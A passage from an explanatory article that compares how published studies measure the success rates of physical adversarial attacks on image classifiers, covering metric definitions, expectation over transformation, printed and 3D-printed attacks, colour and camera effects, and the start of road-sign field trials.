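# Comparing attack success rates of physical adversarial attacks on image classifiers

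## What a physical attack success rate measures

An image classifier assigns a picture one label from a fixed list. It is now nearly always a neural network, which uses the pixels to compute a score for every label and outputs the label with the highest score. Its clean accuracy is the share of ordinary pictures that it labels correctly. A physical adversarial attack changes an object, its lighting or the camera to make a classifier mislabel the resulting photograph. Black and white stickers on a stop sign are a well-known example. One common form is the adversarial patch, a printed pattern that covers part of a scene or object and that an optimisation program has tuned to cause a wrong label.

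Researchers usually measure how well a physical attack works by its attack success rate (ASR), the share of trials in which the attack succeeds. The definitions of "trial" and "success" vary. A trial may be a single photograph, a video frame, or a person photographed twenty times, and success may mean any wrong label or one particular wrong label. Depending on these choices, the same 100 photographs can give an ASR of 25% or 70%, as a worked example below shows.

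### From optimisation to photograph

*Physical Adversarial Attack Meets Computer Vision* (Wei, Tang and colleagues, 2022), a survey that also scores published attacks, divides a physical attack into four steps. First, the attacker optimises a pattern on a computer, using a classifier as a guide. Second, someone prints the pattern, cuts a sticker, 3D-prints an object or sets up a lamp. Third, they place the result in a real scene and photograph it. Fourth, they give the photograph to the victim model, the classifier on which the attack is tested, and its output label determines whether the attack worked.

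A digital attack skips manufacture and photography, because it edits the pixels after the camera has produced them. The two skipped steps are where much of the effect gets lost. Wei, Pu and colleagues (2022), in *Visual Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in the Physical World*, point to the lens, the sensor, and changes in distance, angle and light, all of which distort the pattern between design and capture. A rate from pasted-in patches is therefore no substitute for a physical trial, meaning a test in which somebody made the thing and took pictures of it. The word "physical" in a title is no guarantee of one, either. In radar target recognition, Lemeire, Law and colleagues (2025), in *SAIPAS*, note that the literature speaks of "physical adversarial attacks" although every evaluation so far, their own included, is a simulation. (Tests in reconstructed scenes fall somewhere between the two.)

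Attacks also differ in their goal. An untargeted attack succeeds if it produces any wrong label, while a targeted attack must produce one wrong label that the attacker chose beforehand. The two success rates can differ on the same photographs. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) put a sticker on a coffee mug, with "cash machine" as the target label, and photographed it from 14 positions. The classifier labelled ten of the photographs "cash machine" and the other four "pitcher", so the targeted ASR was 71.4% and the untargeted ASR was 100%. The untargeted rate is a by-product, because the sticker was optimised for the target label throughout.

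The success rate also depends on how much the attacker knows about the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker optimises with full access to the victim model, including its weights. A transfer attack is optimised on one model and tested on another. Transfer rates are usually lower, but not always. In simulations by Lemeire and colleagues, an arrangement of radar reflectors optimised on one network succeeded in 69.1% of cases against that network and in 76.9% against another.

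### Expectation over transformation

A pattern optimised for one exact view usually stops working when the camera moves. The standard remedy is expectation over transformation (EOT), which Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, introduced. Instead of optimising the pattern for one picture, EOT optimises its average effect over random changes of angle, size, lighting, camera noise and the like. Let $x$ be the original image or surface texture, $x'$ the altered one, $y^*$ the target label, and $t$ a random transformation drawn from a distribution $T$ that the researcher chooses. The objective is

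$$\max_{x'} \; \mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\big[\log P(y^*\mid t(x'))\big] \;-\; \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\big[d(t(x'),\,t(x))\big]$$

The first term is the average log-probability that the classifier gives the target label after the transformation. The second is the average visible difference $d$ between the altered and original versions, and the weight $\lambda$ sets the penalty on this difference. At each step, the program draws a new batch of transformations, averages over them and adjusts $x'$. For a solid object, $t$ can be a rendering process that turns a surface texture into a picture from a random viewpoint.

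EOT matters for measurement because the distribution of transformations it optimizes over is also used to compute the success rate. Athalye and colleagues score an attack by its "adversariality", the probability that the classifier outputs the target label under a transformation drawn from $T$. This is a targeted ASR in which each trial is a random view. It depends on both the pattern and the chosen range of views, so a wider range would generally give a different number for the same pattern.

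Their simulated test on flat images also shows that accuracy on unaltered images falls under such a range. They altered 1,000 images and applied 1,000 random transformations to each. On average, the altered images received the target label in 96.4% of views. The unaltered originals, under the same kinds of transformation, received their correct label in only 70.0%. The classifier therefore mislabelled 30% of the clean views without any attack, and an untargeted count over all views would have counted those errors as attack successes. This barely affects the targeted count, because the originals received the target label in only 0.01% of views.

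When optimising an attack, Eykholt and colleagues combine real photographs of the object, taken at various distances and angles, with synthetic transformations, because synthetic transformations alone may miss physical effects. Two attacks that both use EOT in the broad sense may therefore have trained on quite different sets of views.

### The datasets behind the classifiers

Four labelled image datasets recur in this literature. Researchers train the victim models on them and, in digital tests, also attack images from them.

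| Dataset | Content | Classes | Image size in pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (the usual competition version) | Photographs of objects and animals | 1,000 | Varies; many classifiers take 224 × 224 or 299 × 299 |
| CIFAR-10 | Small pictures of animals and vehicles | 10 | 32 × 32 |
| GTSRB | German traffic signs | 43 | From 15 × 15 to 250 × 250 |
| LISA | US traffic signs | 47 | Signs from 6 × 6 to 167 × 168 |

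Image size and the list of classes both affect success rates. A patch that covers 5% of the image has about 2,500 pixels at 224 × 224 and about 50 at 32 × 32. The list of classes affects how easily the classifier can be wrong. ImageNet has five kinds of turtle, so under a strict reading, an untargeted attack that makes the classifier mistake one kind for another would count as a success. Athalye and colleagues avoid this by accepting any of the five as correct for their turtle.

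The name of a dataset does not fully specify the test. LISA has very few examples of some signs, so Eykholt and colleagues kept only the 17 most common types. For their GTSRB classifier, they had no German stop signs to photograph, so they replaced the German stop signs in the training and test data with American ones from LISA. Their "ASR on GTSRB" is therefore the success rate against a classifier trained on a modified version of GTSRB.

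### Five measures from one trial

Suppose a team photographs an object from 100 camera positions, once clean and once with the attack in place. The classifier labels 80 of the clean photographs correctly. Under attack, it still labels the object correctly from 26 of those 80 positions. It also labels the object correctly from 4 of the 20 positions where it mislabeled the clean photograph, perhaps because the second photograph was sharper.

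| | Correct under attack | Wrong under attack | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct when clean | 26 | 54 | 80 |
| Wrong when clean | 4 | 16 | 20 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

Suppose also that 25 of the attacked photographs receive the attacker's target label. Let *N* be the number of positions (100), *C* the number classified correctly when clean (80), *K* the number correct both clean and under attack (26), *R* the number correct only under attack (4) and *T* the number given the target label under attack (25). The common measures are as follows.

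| Measure | Formula | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| Raw ASR (untargeted) | (*N* − *K* − *R*) / *N* | 70 / 100 = 70% |
| Conditional ASR (untargeted) | (*C* − *K*) / *C* | 54 / 80 = 67.5% |
| Relative accuracy loss | 1 − (*K* + *R*) / *C* | 1 − 30 / 80 = 62.5% |
| Attack gain | (*C* − *K* − *R*) / *N* | 70% − 20% = 50 points |
| Targeted ASR | *T* / *N* | 25 / 100 = 25% |

Raw ASR is the error rate under attack. The survey *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (2025) lists it as the primary metric for classifiers and defines it as the number of successful adversarial examples divided by the total number of adversarial examples. Physical trials also use it. For example, *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods* (2025), a study of person detection, divides by all test images and counts a success whenever the detector draws no sufficiently accurate box around the person. The weakness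 of raw ASR is that it attributes every error to the attack. In the example, an attack that changed nothing would still score 20%.

Conditional ASR excludes positions where the model was wrong even without the attack. Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026), in *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, condition ASR this way to separate failures caused by an attack from existing errors, which makes models with different clean accuracy easier to compare. The measure goes by several names. Lemeire and colleagues use "fooling rate" and trace the idea back through "attack success rate" to "error rate", so readers have to check the denominator rather than rely on the name.

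Attack gain is the failure rate with the attack minus the failure rate without it, and relative accuracy loss is that gain divided by clean accuracy (0.50 / 0.80 = 0.625). A reader can compute both from any paper that reports accuracy with and without the attack. Conditional ASR exceeds relative accuracy loss by *R* / *C*, the number of recovered positions divided by the number classified correctly without the attack, which here is 4 / 80, or 5 points. The two measures are equal in many digital studies. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026), for instance, applies the attack only to images that the model already labels correctly, so no image can recover. In a physical test, a sticker on a sign appears in every photograph, including those the model would have misclassified without it, so recoveries can occur.

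The gain cannot exceed clean accuracy. An attack that reduces a model's accuracy from 50% to zero has a gain of 50 points, while one that reduces it from 100% to zero has a gain of 100 points. Conditional ASR and relative accuracy loss would be 100% in both cases.

Conditioning also creates a problem, because the denominator then depends on the model. *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026), a digital study, notes that the set of correctly labelled images may differ between models even when all of them receive the same files. In a physical trial, those sets may also differ systematically. If one classifier labels a sign correctly from every position and another only from the 60 nearest, the second model's conditional ASR describes only near views. Whether this makes the second model look more or less robust depends on how the attack's success rate changes with distance.

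For targeted attacks, the choice of denominator can matter even more. The 25% in the example is a share of all 100 photographs. Eykholt and colleagues count a targeted success only if the clean photograph from the same position was classified correctly, and divide by the number of correct clean photographs. In the example, this conditional targeted ASR could be anywhere from 9 / 80 (11%) to 25 / 80 (31%), because up to 16 of the 25 target labels could come from positions where the classifier was wrong both with and without the attack. *Let the Carrier Carry the Attack* (2026) uses a stricter filter. It counts a success when the target is among the model's five highest-scoring labels, and first drops every image where this was already true without the attack. In one setting this removed 11 of 600 images.

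### Clean and attacked photographs are separate exposures

Conditional ASR takes no extra effort to measure on a computer, because the clean and attacked images differ only in the added pattern. Physical trials lack such an exact pair. The experimenter photographs the object before and after attaching the sticker, and between the two photographs the tripod may shift or a passing cloud may change the light.

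Eykholt and colleagues match photographs by camera position, comparing the clean and the attacked sign only at the same distance and angle. This works when the camera is stationary, but in a drive-by test, where the frames come from a vehicle approaching the object, no frame from the second run exactly repeats a position from the first. This did not matter for their main road sign classifier, because it labelled every clean sign correctly in both the stationary photographs and the video frames. When clean accuracy is 100%, raw ASR, conditional ASR, relative accuracy loss and attack gain are equal.

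When clean accuracy is lower and the photographs are unpaired, only the totals are known. Suppose the classifier is correct on 80 of 100 clean photographs and 30 of 100 attacked ones. The number of positions where it was correct both times could be anywhere from 10 to 30, so conditional ASR could be anywhere from 62.5% to 87.5%. The lower end is always the relative accuracy loss. A compromise is to sort the photographs into condition bins, each covering one range of distance and angle, and compare accuracy within each bin. This gives an attack gain and a relative accuracy loss for each bin. It does not give an exact conditional ASR, but the possible range narrows in bins where clean accuracy is close to 100%.

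Even perfect pairing leaves some noise in the measure. Suppose the team photographs the clean object twice from each of 100 positions, with no attack attached, and the classifier has an independent 80% chance of being right on each photograph. Of the 80 or so positions it gets right the first time, it will get about 16 wrong the second time. The conditional ASR is then about 20% even though there was no attack, while the attack gain is zero on average. If the errors instead depend only on position (for example, the classifier always fails at 40 feet), both measures are zero. Real trials presumably fall in between, and repeated clean photographs from each position would show where. Without those repeats, attack gain is the safer measure for a classifier that is unreliable on clean photographs, and conditional ASR is safer for one that is reliable.

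### The effect of covering the object

Because a clean photograph usually shows the object with nothing attached, the measures above credit the optimised pattern with failures that any sticker of that size would cause by hiding part of the object. Some recent studies use a different baseline. *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness* (2026), which concerns person detection, first covers the same area with a plain grey patch. It keeps only the images in which the model still finds the person, and reports the share of those in which the adversarial patch causes a failure. It argues against subtracting one failure rate from the other, for a reason similar to the ceiling on attack gain. If the grey patch alone causes failures in 60 of 100 images and the adversarial patch causes failures in the same 60 plus 30 more, subtraction gives 30 percentage points, although the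 pattern caused failures in 30 of the 40 remaining images, or 75%.

Merely covering part of an object can account for most of an attack's measured success or very little of it. In *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026) tested decals on vehicle roofs seen from the air and subtracted the result of a control decal of the same size. Raw success against object detectors came largely from the presence of an applied object, and no detector showed a net effect above 2.6 points. Lemeire and colleagues found the reverse in simulated radar images, where reflectors at random places and tilts, spaced to cover every direction, reached a fooling rate of 7.4%, compared with 69.1% for optimised ones. Neither result applies directly to classifiers of ordinary photographs, so a physical trial of those classifiers needs a third set of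 exposures, with a plain sticker in place of the optimised one.

### What counts as one success

All the measures so far treat one photograph as one trial. *CAAP* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study of patches that people place on the palm to mislead palmprint recognition, does the same in its digital tests. There, untargeted ASR is the share of correctly recognised images that the model misclassifies after the attack, and targeted ASR also excludes images that the model already assigned to the target identity. The physical test instead counts each person as one trial. It used 10 people, each photographed 20 times for the untargeted attack and 20 times for the targeted one, for a total of 400 photographs. An untargeted attack on a person succeeds if the model misclassifies at least one of the 20 photographs, and a targeted attack succeeds if the model assigns at least one of them to the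 target identity.

If each of 20 photographs has an independent chance *p* of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^20. A patch that works in 10% of photographs then scores about 88%.

| Chance per photograph | Rate under the at-least-one-of-20 rule |
|---|---|
| 1% | 18% |
| 5% | 64% |
| 10% | 88% |
| 20% | 99% |

Someone at a palmprint scanner may be able to keep trying, and one false match is enough to get in. Counting an attack as successful if any of 20 attempts works is therefore a reasonable measure of security, provided that the scanner allows 20 attempts. The resulting rate is not comparable with per-photograph rates, so the two cannot go in the same column.

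A reader also cannot convert the at-least-one rate back to a per-photograph rate. Photographs of the same palm with the same patch are not independent, and the at-least-one rate depends strongly on how the successes cluster. For example, 20 successes among 200 photographs of ten people give a per-photograph rate of 10%, but the at-least-one rate is 10% if all the successes come from one person and 100% if each person contributes two. Ten people are also a small sample, so even a result of ten out of ten is compatible with a true rate as low as 69% at the usual 95% level.

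For untargeted attacks, the rule also lets ordinary mistakes raise the success rate. If errors were independent, a recogniser that misreads 1% of clean photographs would misread at least one in a set of 20 for 18% of people, even without a patch. Liu and colleagues report that their models have near-perfect clean accuracy on the datasets, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because even a small error rate per image adds up over twenty images. Targeted success rates are much less affected, because a random mistake seldom matches the one identity the attacker chose.

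Other ways of grouping photographs lower the success rate. A car approaching a sign sees it many times, and Eykholt and colleagues expect that a vehicle would classify every tenth frame or so and take a majority vote. With the same 10% chance of misclassification per photograph and the same 20 independent photographs, the probability that more than half are misclassified is below one in a million, compared with 88% for at least one.

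A best-of-many rule can also go unnoticed in the choice of attack. Mamede and colleagues built 60 deepfake detectors and tested digital transfer attacks between them. Averaged over source models, ASR was 7.21% for one attack method and 19.52% for the other. The mean ASR rose to 64.48% when a hypothetical attacker could use the source model and method that worked best for each image, excluding sources that shared the target's architecture or were trained on all of its training data. Both kinds of figure are correct, but the lower ones describe an attacker who uses a single source model without knowing how well it transfers, while the higher one describes an attacker who is counted as successful on an image if any of the allowed combinations works.

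## Photographs of printed images and 3D-printed objects

The simplest physical test is to print an altered image and photograph the printout. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) did this with Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, in *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*. They changed every pixel slightly instead of adding a patch. The largest change allowed to any colour value, ε, was 2, 4, 8 or 16 on a scale from 0 to 255. At these limits, people see faint noise or nothing.

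They compared three ways of computing the change. The fast method takes a single step and moves every colour value by the full ε in the direction that raises the classifier's error. The basic iterative method takes many steps of one unit, recomputes the direction after each, and stays within ε of the original. The least-likely-class method takes the same small steps towards the label to which the classifier assigns the lowest probability for the image. All three are white-box attacks, and none accounts for the effects of a printer or camera.

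### Printed pages photographed with a phone

Kurakin and colleagues printed clean and altered images in pairs, several pairs to a sheet, on one office printer. They photographed the sheets by hand with one phone, in normal indoor light and from roughly straight ahead. A program then located QR codes in the corners of each sheet, straightened the picture and cut out the images. Both versions of an image appear in the same photograph, so they share the same light and camera position, which avoids most of the problems of photographing them separately. When the program missed a QR code, the researchers discarded the whole photograph. This typically removed 3% to 6% of the images and never more than 10%, so the results cover only photographs clear enough for the program to read the codes.

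Their main measure is the destruction rate, the share of digital successes that the photograph undoes. Let $C(X,y)$ be 1 if the classifier gives image $X$ the label $y$, and 0 otherwise. For the $k$-th image, $X^k$ is the clean version, $X^k_{adv}$ the altered version and $y^k$ the true label. $T$ stands for printing, photographing and cropping. Then

$$d=\frac{\sum_k C(X^k,y^k)\,\big[1-C(X^k_{adv},y^k)\big]\,C\big(T(X^k_{adv}),y^k\big)}{\sum_k C(X^k,y^k)\,\big[1-C(X^k_{adv},y^k)\big]}$$

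The denominator is the number of images that, before printing, the classifier labels correctly when clean and wrongly when altered. The numerator is the number of those altered images that it labels correctly in the photograph. If 15 out of 60 are labeled correctly again, *d* is 25%.

The destruction rate *d* covers only images that fooled the classifier before they were photographed, so 1 − *d* is not an attack success rate. If a method fools the classifier on only ten files, and nine of those still fool it as photographs, the destruction rate is 10%. An image that changes from one wrong label to another also counts as a surviving success. The study therefore gives no targeted ASR for the least-likely-class method, even though that method aims at a particular label.

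For each method and each ε, Kurakin and colleagues used two sets of 102 images, one drawn at random and one "prefiltered". The prefiltered set contained only images that the classifier labelled correctly when clean and wrongly, with a confidence of at least 0.8, when altered. This represents an attacker who can choose which picture to show the camera. The table gives the percentage of photographed images labelled correctly and the destruction rate. In the prefiltered set, every altered image fools the classifier before it is photographed, so the percentage labelled correctly afterwards equals the destruction rate.

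| Method | ε | Random: clean correct | Random: altered correct | Random: destruction rate | Prefiltered: clean correct | Prefiltered: altered correct (= destruction rate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 16 | 79.8 | 36.4 | 12.5 | 81.8 | 5.1 |
| Fast | 8 | 70.6 | 49.0 | 33.3 | 77.1 | 14.6 |
| Fast | 4 | 72.5 | 52.9 | 46.7 | 81.4 | 32.4 |
| Fast | 2 | 65.7 | 54.5 | 61.1 | 88.9 | 49.5 |
| Basic iterative | 16 | 72.9 | 49.0 | 40.4 | 93.3 | 60.0 |
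| Basic iterative | 8 | 72.5 | 51.0 | 52.1 | 89.2 | 64.7 |
| Basic iterative | 4 | 63.7 | 48.0 | 52.4 | 92.2 | 77.5 |
| Basic iterative | 2 | 70.7 | 62.6 | 71.7 | 93.9 | 80.8 |
| Least-likely class | 16 | 71.1 | 60.0 | 72.2 | 95.8 | 87.5 |
| Least-likely class | 8 | 76.5 | 69.6 | 86.3 | 96.0 | 88.9 |
| Least-likely class | 4 | 76.8 | 75.8 | 90.3 | 93.9 | 91.9 |
| Least-likely class | 2 | 71.6 | 68.6 | 82.1 | 92.2 | 93.1 |

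When the fast method was applied to random images at ε = 16, the classifier mislabelled 63.6% of the altered images in the photographs (the raw ASR). It also mislabelled 20.2% of the clean images on the same sheets, so the attack gain is 43.4 points and the relative accuracy loss is 54%. The conditional ASR can only be narrowed to between 54% and 80% from the published totals. Kurakin and colleagues also report a stricter count, in which the attack succeeds only if the correct label is missing from the classifier's five highest-scoring labels. By that count, the raw ASR is 32.3%.

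Small differences between rows mean little because each setting had its own random sample, and accuracy on the clean files, before printing, ranged from 71.6% to 85.3% across the samples. The destruction rates are based on even fewer images. For example, the 12.5% rate for the fast method at ε = 16 is about six images out of fifty.

### Why single-step changes survived better

Before printing, the least-likely-class method was by far the strongest. At ε = 16 on random images, the classifier correctly labeled 1.0% of the files altered by this method, compared with 28.4% for the basic iterative method and 36.3% for the fast method. The order reversed in the photographs, where the classifier correctly labeled 60.0% for the least-likely-class method, 49.0% for the basic iterative method and 36.4% for the fast method.

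Kurakin and colleagues suggest that this is because iterative methods find subtler changes, which printing and photographing are more likely to destroy. Repeated small steps give a finer pattern than a single large step does, and that pattern depends on the exact combination of many pixel values. A second experiment on 1,000 images, which applied one digital distortion at a time at ε = 16, fits this explanation. Changes in brightness and contrast undid fewer than 5% of successful attacks by the fast and basic iterative methods, and fewer than 20% by the least-likely-class method. Blur, added noise and JPEG compression, which all disturb fine detail, undid up to 80% or 90% of successful attacks by the iterative methods.

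One would expect an attacker to do better by choosing images on which the attack already works with high confidence. The fast method did do better: at ε = 16, prefiltering cut its destruction rate from 12.5% to 5.1%. For the two iterative methods, however, the destruction rate rose in all eight settings. Kurakin and colleagues think that iterative methods often reach very high confidence by fitting the pattern closely to the exact pixels, and that this fit does not survive the photograph. High digital confidence would then be a sign of a fragile pattern. (The confidence threshold may also have applied to the clean versions, since the paper's notation allows that reading. The prefiltered pictures would then have been easy ones to recognise, which would also help the correct label return.)

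The raw ASR of the iterative methods fell too. For the basic iterative method at ε = 16, for example, it was 51.0% in the random set and 40.0% in the prefiltered set. Much of this fall came from ordinary errors, because the classifier mislabelled 27.1% of the clean photographs in the random set and only 6.7% in the prefiltered set. The attack gain for that method and setting rose from 23.9 to 33.3 points. Across the eight iterative settings, the gain rose in five and fell in three, so by this measure prefiltering did not clearly help or hurt.

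### The turtle and the baseball

Athalye and colleagues attacked Inception v3 with 3D-printed objects, which can be photographed from any side, whereas a sheet of paper photographed from straight ahead tests only one view. They printed a turtle and a baseball whose surface colours they had optimised with EOT over rendered views. The randomly chosen target labels were "rifle" for the turtle and "espresso" for the baseball. They then took 100 photographs of each object while walking around it and moving it up and down. They avoid calling these viewpoints random because they did not sample them from a defined range.

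| Label in the photograph | Turtle | Baseball |
|---|---|---|
| The target label | 82% | 59% |
| Another wrong label | 16% | 31% |
| The correct label | 2% | 10% |

The classifier labelled unaltered prints of both objects correctly in every photograph, so raw and conditional ASR are the same here. The ASR does depend on the definition of success. The turtle's ASR is 82% if only "rifle" counts as success and 98% if any wrong label counts. For the baseball, the same change raises the ASR from 59% to 90%. Under the at-least-one rule in Liu and colleagues' palmprint study, with each object as one trial, both objects would count as successes.

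There is also a case for a definition in between, which would count labels close to the target. After "rifle", the turtle's most common labels were "revolver", "holster" and "assault rifle". Someone worried that a camera will mistake a harmless object for a gun would count at least some of these, which would give a rate between 82% and 98%. When the classifier did not label the baseball "espresso", it often labeled it "coffee" or "bakery".

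The turtle's 82% success rate comes from 100 photographs, which gives a 95% interval of about 73% to 89% if the photographs are treated as independent. That interval applies only to photographs of this turtle. Simulations by Athalye and colleagues suggest that success rates vary widely across objects and target labels. The team rendered ten 3D models, with 20 target labels each, from 100 random views. On average, the classifier gave the target label in 83.4% of views, but the standard deviation across the 200 combinations was 21.7 points, with a long tail of low success rates.

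The classifier correctly labelled the unaltered 3D models in 68.8% of rendered views, and the two clean prints in 100% of photographs. Either these two objects are easier to recognise than the average model, or the photographed views were easier than the rendered ones.

### The toaster patch

The turtle's pattern fits one object, whereas Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, optimised a patch that is meant to work in any scene, with "toaster" as the target label. In their example, the classifier VGG16 labels a photograph of a banana and a notebook on a table as "banana" with 97% confidence, and as "toaster" with 99% confidence when the printed patch is added to the table. These percentages are the classifier's scores for single photographs. Brown and colleagues put the patch in various real scenes and published a video, but they did not count trials, so the study has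 no physical ASR.

"Adversarial Patch" reports success rates only from a digital test. For each patch size, the researchers pasted the patch at random places on 400 random ImageNet images. They optimised one version on five classifiers and tested it on the same five, and optimised another on four and tested it on the fifth. As a control, they pasted in a picture of a real toaster, which did much worse than the optimised patches. The printed demonstration has no such control. A table that lists the digital curves as the success rate of a "physical patch" would therefore mislabel them.

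Brown and colleagues also pointed a phone app called Demitasse at the printed patch. They had not used the app's classifier in the optimisation. The attack transferred to some extent, but only when the patch filled a large part of the image. They suggest that the patch might have done better if they had optimised it for printing. But the app test differed from the digital test in its classifier as well as in its use of print and a camera, so we cannot tell how much each difference affected the result.

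### Lines drawn by hand

Scanning a printed image can change the label a classifier gives it, even though a flatbed scanner keeps angle, distance and light nearly constant. In *Human-Producible Adversarial Examples*, Khachaturov, Gao and colleagues (2023) asked four people to copy a few black lines onto printed ImageNet images with a marker, and then scanned the pages. They attacked YOLOv8n-cls, a small ImageNet classifier. Only 65.9% of the unmarked prints kept their original label after scanning.

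Khachaturov and colleagues excluded images whose label changed when printed without the attack, and images on which the attack had failed digitally. Their rates are therefore closer to one minus the destruction rate than to an ASR. They optimised some of the lines to tolerate drawing errors. In the untargeted test, 77.8% of the images with these lines received a different label from the clean scan, but only 25.9% received the same wrong label as the digital version. For lines optimised without that tolerance, the figures were 46.2% and 7.7%. The higher figure in each pair measures how often the drawing disrupts the classifier, and the lower one measures how often the digital result carries over.

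These samples are small. The smallest counts that fit the published percentages are 21 of 27 images for the tolerant lines and 18 of 39 for the others.

### A repeat with the printer and camera in the loop

In *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, Xu, Szyller and colleagues (2024) repeated the print-and-photograph design of Kurakin and colleagues, but to test whether changes too small to notice could survive the camera if the optimisation took account of the real printer and phone. They attacked ResNet-50, another ImageNet classifier, using six images, one colour laser printer and one iPhone.

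They tested the fast method and a 12-step iterative attack, each in two versions. The ordinary version uses only the digital file. The other measures the classifier's error on a photograph of the print, then adjusts the file as if the printer and camera had left every pixel unchanged. This assumption is inaccurate, but the adjustments usually change the photograph in the intended direction, because brightening a pixel in the file also brightens it in the photograph. The table shows how many of the six images the classifier labelled correctly, first from the file and then from the photograph.

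| Method | ε | Ordinary: file / photograph | With photographs in the loop: file / photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0 | 5 / 5 | – |
| Fast | 2 | 1 / 4 | 4 / 4 |
| Fast | 4 | 1 / 3 | 3 / 2 |
| Fast | 8 | 0 / 3 | 3 / 1 |
| Fast | 16 | 2 / 2 | 2 / 0 |
| Iterative | 2 | 0 / 3 | 5 / 2 |
| Iterative | 4 | 0 / 3 | 3 / 0 |
| Iterative | 8 | 0 / 3 | 3 / 0 |
| Iterative | 16 | 0 / 2 | 3 / 0 |

The ordinary attacks were much less effective in print, as in the earlier study. When the iterative attack was optimized using photographs, the classifier mislabeled every image at ε = 4 or above. This version was less effective on the digital files than in the photographs. An attack's physical success rate can therefore exceed its digital one, since a pattern tuned for the camera may need to be photographed to work.

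The main result, "zero accuracy", is based on only six images. The classifier already mislabelled one of them without an attack, so the attack changed the outcome for five. With five successes out of five, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate extends down to 48%, and a single failure would have lowered the conditional ASR by 20 points. Xu and colleagues took 113 photographs, but most show intermediate steps of the iterative attack. The results come from 17 sheets, one per setting, all with the same six pictures. They photographed each sheet only once, so they did not measure how much results vary between photographs of the same print.

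The small set also prevents a proper check of Kurakin and colleagues' finding about single-step changes. Without photographs in the loop, the iterative attack succeeded on one more image than the fast method at ε = 2 and on the same number at the other limits, which is too small a difference to establish a contradiction. Xu and colleagues also did not test the finished prints with a second phone, so the result applies to an attacker who can experiment with the same devices that will later be used to produce the victim's photographs.

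### Ink, paper and sensor

Colours change at least twice between the file and the classifier. A printer can produce only a limited range of colours, its gamut, which depends on the ink and paper. When a file contains a colour outside that range, the printing software substitutes one at the edge. The camera then records the light reflected from the paper, adding sensor noise and applying its own colour processing.

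Shrestha and colleagues measured how the printer they used for their vehicle decals altered colours. They printed a chart of 216 colours and scanned it. The median difference between the requested and reproduced colours was 14.4 on the CIEDE2000 scale, where a difference of one or two is barely visible. The average colour intensity fell by 46%. Athalye and colleagues also found large colour errors in 3D printing, and the errors varied between prints.

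In *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World*, Biton, Shams and colleagues (2025) compared three digital patches with photographs of the same patches printed as stickers. They used an industrial printer worth about $35,000 and photographed the stickers with an iPhone 16, a stereo camera and a dashboard camera. On average, 99.3% of the pixels differed between the file and the photograph, but this figure counts even the smallest change in a pixel. The overall size of the difference, which is more informative, was about a quarter smaller for the iPhone than for the other two cameras, assuming that the images had the same number of pixels.

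The camera also affected which of the three stickers differed most from its digital file. One sticker differed most when photographed with the iPhone but least with each of the other two cameras. If such differences affect classification, a ranking of attacks obtained with one camera may not hold for another.

Sensor noise changes pixel values even when the scene stays the same. Biton and colleagues photographed an unchanged laboratory scene every 30 seconds, and on average 78% of the pixels differed between consecutive pictures. In the trials with one photograph per print, a second photograph could therefore have received a different label if the image was close to the classifier's decision boundary.

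In the same study, patches lost much of their effect when printed, though this result is for object detectors, which locate objects in a picture, rather than classifiers. The detectors' average confidence in the attacked objects was 0.97 without a patch, 0.66 with a digital patch and 0.90 with a printed one. Biton and colleagues attribute the loss to colour errors and noise, which is plausible, but they did not test the two causes separately. The confidence scores also cannot be converted into an ASR.

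Attackers have several ways to allow for the colour changes that printing introduces. Sharif and colleagues introduced the non-printability score in 2016 for eyeglass frames that fool face recognition. It penalises colours outside a reference set of printable ones during optimisation. Shrestha and colleagues point out that this set is normally a fixed palette rather than a measurement of the printer in use. A good score therefore does not guarantee that a particular printer can reproduce the pattern. Athalye and colleagues instead treated colour error as another random transformation in EOT, which suits a printer whose errors vary between prints.

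Restricting a pattern to printable colours does not always weaken it. In simulation, Shrestha and colleagues compared patches optimised with the measured gamut and with a generic palette, keeping all 17 other recorded settings the same. They attacked detectors and models that label each pixel of an aerial image. The measured gamut raised the success rate by 12.0 points on one model and lowered it by about the same amount on another. Their physical test could not show which palette works better in print, because they photographed only the measured-gamut decal, on two die-cast model vehicles. It succeeded in none of the 21 photographs taken within the simulated range of altitudes. With so few photographs, the true rate could still be as high as 13.3%, so the test does not rule out the 12.1% found in simulation.

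No study of classifiers from 2025 or 2026 seems to have varied the printer or the camera while keeping the attack fixed. Liu and colleagues came close in their study of palm patches, taking ten photographs with a black-and-white print and ten with coloured prints that look the same in greyscale for each person and attack setting. But they counted an attack as successful if at least one of the 20 photographs succeeded, so the results don't show whether the prints differed in effectiveness. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (2026) cites earlier work in which differences between cameras strongly affected the stability of patch attacks, but it gives no rates for classifiers. Kurakin and colleagues' sheets would suit a test of cameras well, because a team could photograph the same sheet several times with each of several phones and compare the clean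 and altered images within each photograph.

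## Field trials on traffic signs

As a car approaches a road sign, the sign grows in the camera's image and moves to one side. Trials on traffic signs therefore vary distance and angle much more than trials with printed sheets do. Researchers either photograph the altered sign from a fixed set of positions or film it from a moving vehicle.

### RP2 from fifteen positions

Eykholt and colleagues developed Robust Physical Perturbations (RP2), the method behind the coffee mug sticker, mainly for road signs. It is a targeted white-box attack, and they tested it on two classifiers of their own. LISA-CNN, a small network, correctly labels 91% of the LISA test set. GTSRB-CNN has a different design and reaches 95.7% on its modified version of GTSRB. On clean photographs in the trial, LISA-CNN labelled every sign correctly, and GTSRB-CNN was right on 99.4% of 181 stop sign photographs that the team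 took.

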